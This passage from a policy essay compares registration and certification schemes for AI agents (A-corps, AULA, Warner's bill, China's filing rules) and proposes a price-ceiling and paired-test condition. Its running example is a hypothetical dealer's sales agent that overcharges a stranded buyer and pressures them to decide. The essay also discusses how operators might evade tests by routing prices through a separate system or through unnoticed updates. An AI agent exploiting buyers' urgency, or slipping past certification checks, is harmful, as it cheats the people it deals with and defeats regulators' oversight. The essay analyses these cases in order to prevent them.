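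*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI systems. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, and a national registry would list the company's owners, its public keys and the limits of each agent's authority. An agent might have permission to deal only in one class of asset, up to $10,000, until a certain date. A deal outside those limits would fail to verify, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

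The deal itself shows whether an agent kept within these limits, but not why it set a particular price. A registry could still enforce a price ceiling. If the dealer's agent were authorized to sell each van only at or below a price fixed in advance, a quote of $10,800 for the $9,000 van would fail verification, and nobody would have to work out what the agent knew.

Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that take significant actions in public. Businesses that deal with agents would have to check the agents' credentials, and might share liability if they did not. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that if counterparties must check registration, revoking an agent's registration works as an "off-switch", because the agent then has no one to deal with.

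Blycha, Myint and colleagues published the newest scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI* in November 2026. They compare registering an agent to registering a company before it can trade or a vehicle before it can use the road. Each agent would have a legally responsible person on record, ideally from its creation. Before each significant act, software would check the act against the agent's recorded authority, the relevant contracts and the applicable law, then allow it, refuse it or send it to a person for a decision.

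AULA could stop an illegal quote before it reaches the buyer, which none of the tracing schemes can do. But its rules come from legislation and the parties' agreements, so it would protect the van buyer only if one of them included the prohibition. The software could also check the amount of a quote more easily than the reason for it, so a ceiling would again be the most practical rule to enforce.

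### China's filing system

China's rules on recommendation algorithms are the nearest working precedent. A provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launching it. The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm and includes a self-assessment. The provider must also report any changes within ten working days. A company that fails to file and ignores a warning risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a suspension of updates to its service.

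The same rules forbid unreasonable price differences between consumers, so they already combine a register with a duty to the counterparty. But the company does not have to pass a pricing test before launch, and a van dealer's sales agent probably would not have to file at all. Hadfield mentions a separate Chinese draft standard from 2024 that would require a model to answer a set percentage of test questions correctly to get a licence. A limit on the price gap between matched buyers would be a similar requirement.

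| Scheme | Who registers | What someone checks | Sanction | Whom the duties protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill (June draft) | Providers of agents that act for users on very large platforms | Compliance with duties to the user | Removal from the register, loss of access, fines | The agent's user |
| Agent profiles | Agents, each linked to a responsible person | Whatever the counterparty asks for | Counterparties refuse to deal | No duty; the counterparty can trace the owner |
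| A-corps | Companies that AI systems run | Ownership, identity and authority | Failed transactions, liability, penalties for false credentials | The counterparty, but only against lack of authority and ordinary legal wrongs |
| AULA | Every agent that takes significant actions | Each act, against recorded authority and law | Refused acts, revocation | Whomever the law or a contract already protects |
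| China's filing system | Providers of certain influential algorithms | The provider's description and self-assessment | Warnings, fines, suspended updates | Consumers, under a separate article |

### A model condition

The following condition could go into a certifier's standard, a regulator's licence or a marketplace's terms. It combines a ceiling, which is easy to enforce, with a test for subtler differences below that ceiling.

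| Part | What the condition requires | The van dealer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Barred information | Facts and inferences about the buyer's urgency, health, finances or alternatives may not raise the price or cost the buyer a reduction that others get | The breakdown, the Monday job, the buyer's savings and the lack of other offers |
| Permitted uses | The agent may use these facts to choose goods, arrange delivery, charge a documented extra cost, or lower the price on published grounds | $120 for Sunday delivery; $8,400 for a buyer who qualifies for a hardship discount |
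| Test | Before launch, an independent tester runs matched buyers on new cases, and the average surcharge must be below a published limit | 1,000 pairs and a limit of $50, with a separate look at any gap above $500 |
| Evidence | The operator fixes its ceiling prices before buyers make contact, proves which version of the agent made each quote, and logs every data lookup | Each morning, a coded price for every van in a public log; an attestation with every quote |
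| Re-testing | After any change to the model, instructions, pricing code, data sources or training, the agent may sell only at the ceiling price or under fixed discount rules until it passes again | $9,000 for everyone, or less for those who qualify for a published discount |

Under this condition, the stranded buyer pays $9,120 with Sunday delivery. The $10,800 quote fails because it exceeds the price in the log. An agent that stayed below $9,000 but gave discounts only to buyers who were not in a hurry would pass that price check but fail the paired test. An agent that told the buyer to decide today because of the Monday job would violate the second part of the condition, since applying pressure is not a permitted use. Proxies and memory between visits need the separate checks described earlier.

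The ceiling also has to be a price that many customers pay. As with the baseline for discounts, at least half of sales should be at that price. If the dealer sells only a few vans, an independent valuation should support the ceiling instead.

The number of pairs matters to the dealer as well as the buyer. Let *d* be the average extra amount that stranded buyers pay in the test, *s* the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and *n* the number of pairs. The agent passes if:

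d + 1.96 × s/√n < $50

If haggling gives a standard deviation of $400, the margin of error with 500 pairs is about $35, so the measured gap has to be below $15. A fair agent would fail this test about one time in five. With 1,000 pairs, the margin falls to about $25, and a fair agent would fail about one time in 40. An agent that does not haggle has much less variation in its prices and could pass with far fewer pairs, which gives dealers a reason to choose a simple pricing system.

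Hadfield's *regulatory markets* are one way to organise the testing. The government would set the outcome, here the $50 limit, and license private companies to develop the methods and supervise the firms that hire them. These companies would compete for customers, so the government would have to check that they don't compete by being lenient. Warner's draft disqualifies a certifier that gets most of its revenue from one provider, but a certifier with five equally large customers would qualify and could still be lenient for fear of losing one of them. The government should therefore choose the test cases itself and rerun a sample of the tests.

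The regulator also needs oversight. Goodman points out that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss FTC commissioners, and that the registration requirement may depend on the agency being more independent than it now is. An official who can remove an agent from the market can use that power against an out-of-favour company. A published numerical limit and a right to appeal would make such misuse harder than a general duty to act fairly would.

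### Compared with liability, platform rules and voluntary schemes

Liability after harm has a clear advantage over an entry test, because a court can deal with a trick that no tester anticipated. It also costs nothing for a dealer that never overcharges. But as Cheong and Zou found with unconscionability, the buyer has to discover the wrong and then fit it into a doctrine that courts developed for people. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar problem in tort law, where courts look for a link between someone's intention and the harm, even though nobody may have programmed or expected what the agent did.

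Low detection rates make the problem worse. If one overcharged van buyer in 100 finds out and wins in court, each award would have to be at least $1,800 ÷ 0.01 = $180,000 to remove the dealer's profit. Few courts would order that for an $1,800 loss. An entry test doesn't depend on buyers finding out, because the tester creates the stranded buyers and knows what each one revealed.

Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. According to Blycha and colleagues, Kolt is also concerned that a principal's liability may depend on how much control it has over the agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. The model condition avoids this second problem because the operator has to show that the restraint works before the agent makes any sale.

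The two approaches work best together, provided that a certificate counts only as evidence that the agent passed the test. If it created a presumption of compliance, as it would under Warner's draft, a buyer who had found a failure that the test missed would have to overcome that presumption.

A bond could make later claims easier to collect. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that pays out if the operator does wrong. If a dealer sells 200 vans a year and one buyer in ten is stranded, it could overcharge by at most 20 × $1,800 = $36,000, so a bond of that size would cover a full year's refunds. Werbach would encourage voluntary registration by offering operators legal protections, so here too the law would have to ensure that those protections did not defeat the buyer's claim.

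Marketplaces could act sooner than legislatures. Reid and colleagues suggest that platform terms specify acceptable conduct for agents and give the parties a period in which to cancel expensive deals. A three-day cancellation right would be little use to someone who needs the van on Monday, but a right to a later refund of the surcharge would help. A marketplace can also see and compare thousands of quotes. However, it often earns a share of the price, so it can profit from overcharges. At a 5 percent commission, the marketplace would earn $90 from the overcharge on one van.

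Warner's bill could complicate such rules. The June draft requires very large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms, and it prohibits changes to the terms of use that unreasonably undermine their access. A marketplace that imposed a pricing test only on agents from other companies would risk a complaint. Applying the test to every seller, human or automated, would be safer.

Voluntary schemes are the easiest to start. In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson, who discloses an advisory role in the project, supports a registry where owners of public-facing agents could list them under the internet domain ".agent". But Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration is not enough. Some agents will present false credentials. Some counterparties want anonymity, and others would prefer not to ask questions that lose them business. People harmed by an agent they never dealt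 with have no chance to check it. A voluntary certificate, like a disclosure notice, would also do little for a buyer with no time to compare sellers.

### Objections

Critics of registration ask how it could bind an agent that never registers. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* examines a proposal to address this by making everyone an agent needs, such as payment companies and suppliers of computing power, liable for dealing with an unregistered agent. Blycha and colleagues admit that this approach becomes less effective as the number of unregistered agents grows, because those agents can deal with one another.

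That worry is more serious for an anonymous agent on a rented server than for a car dealer. The dealer has premises, a bank account and often a trading licence, so a regulator can attach the condition to the business. The dealer is more likely to avoid the condition by claiming that it has no agent, since a salesperson could read each price from a screen and type it into the chat. The condition should therefore cover any system that sets or recommends a price, even if a person can overrule it.

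The cost to small firms is a stronger objection. If an independent test costs $10,000, a dealer that sells 50 vans a year would pay $200 per van, while a chain that sells 20,000 would pay 50 cents. Small dealers would be at a disadvantage even if they had never exploited anyone. But most of them will buy an agent instead of building one, and the supplier could pay for a single test. If 400 dealers shared the cost, the test would cost each one $25.

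A shared certificate is valid only if every dealer runs the same agent. The supplier would have to lock the instructions and data connections and let dealers change only settings such as stock, ceiling prices and delivery charges. A dealer that wanted to add customer files or its own sales instructions would need its own test. A dealer that sold only at advertised prices could publish them instead of taking the test, which gives the smallest firms a nearly free way to comply.

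Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a model over the internet find it hard to tell whether its provider has since changed it. If a provider updates its model every month and an evaluation takes 180 days, the model will always have changed before the evaluation ends. Blycha and colleagues, discussing military systems, treat an unauthorised learning update as grounds for revoking an agent's authority. Applied strictly to sales agents, that rule would shut down businesses over harmless changes and might discourage them from fixing security faults.

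The fallback in the model condition is a better answer. After an update, the dealer can keep selling, but only at the ceiling price or under fixed discount rules until the automated test is complete. Code outside the model enforces the ceiling, so even an unnoticed update could not bring back the $10,800 quote. Such an update could still affect who gets a discount, so the regulator should also send test buyers at unannounced times.

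An operator might instead move the exploitation into a separate pricing system. The certified agent would request the van's "market value" from that system, receive $10,800 and pass it on. Warner's draft partly addresses this by letting an agent hand its authority to another company's system only if that system accepts the same duties. But the dealer could say that the pricing system has no authority and only supplies a number, or that it belongs to the dealer rather than to another company.

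The model condition avoids that argument by covering the whole path from the buyer's first message to the final contract. The tester sends messages to the complete system, so it does not matter which component adds the $1,800. The morning log adds protection, but not against data bought the night before, so the condition also needs an inspection of the system's data sources.

Finally, buyers might not check a seller's registration. Most people would not know how, and someone who needs a van by Monday may not take the time. Hadfield compares the duty to check with the duties of employers and banks, which can face penalties if they hire or lend without verifying who they are dealing with. Such penalties are reasonable for a business, but it would be perverse to penalize the stranded buyer, because the condition is supposed to protect them.

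The marketplace and the payment company should do the checking instead. They already handle every sale, and Arbel and colleagues expect a credential check to take milliseconds. If the quote is above the logged price or the registration has lapsed, the payment fails and the dealer has to send a new quote. For sales outside a marketplace, Chan and colleagues suggest automatic warnings like those web browsers give about insecure sites. A buyer who pays in cash after a phone call would get neither protection and would have to rely on the dealer's licence and the courts.
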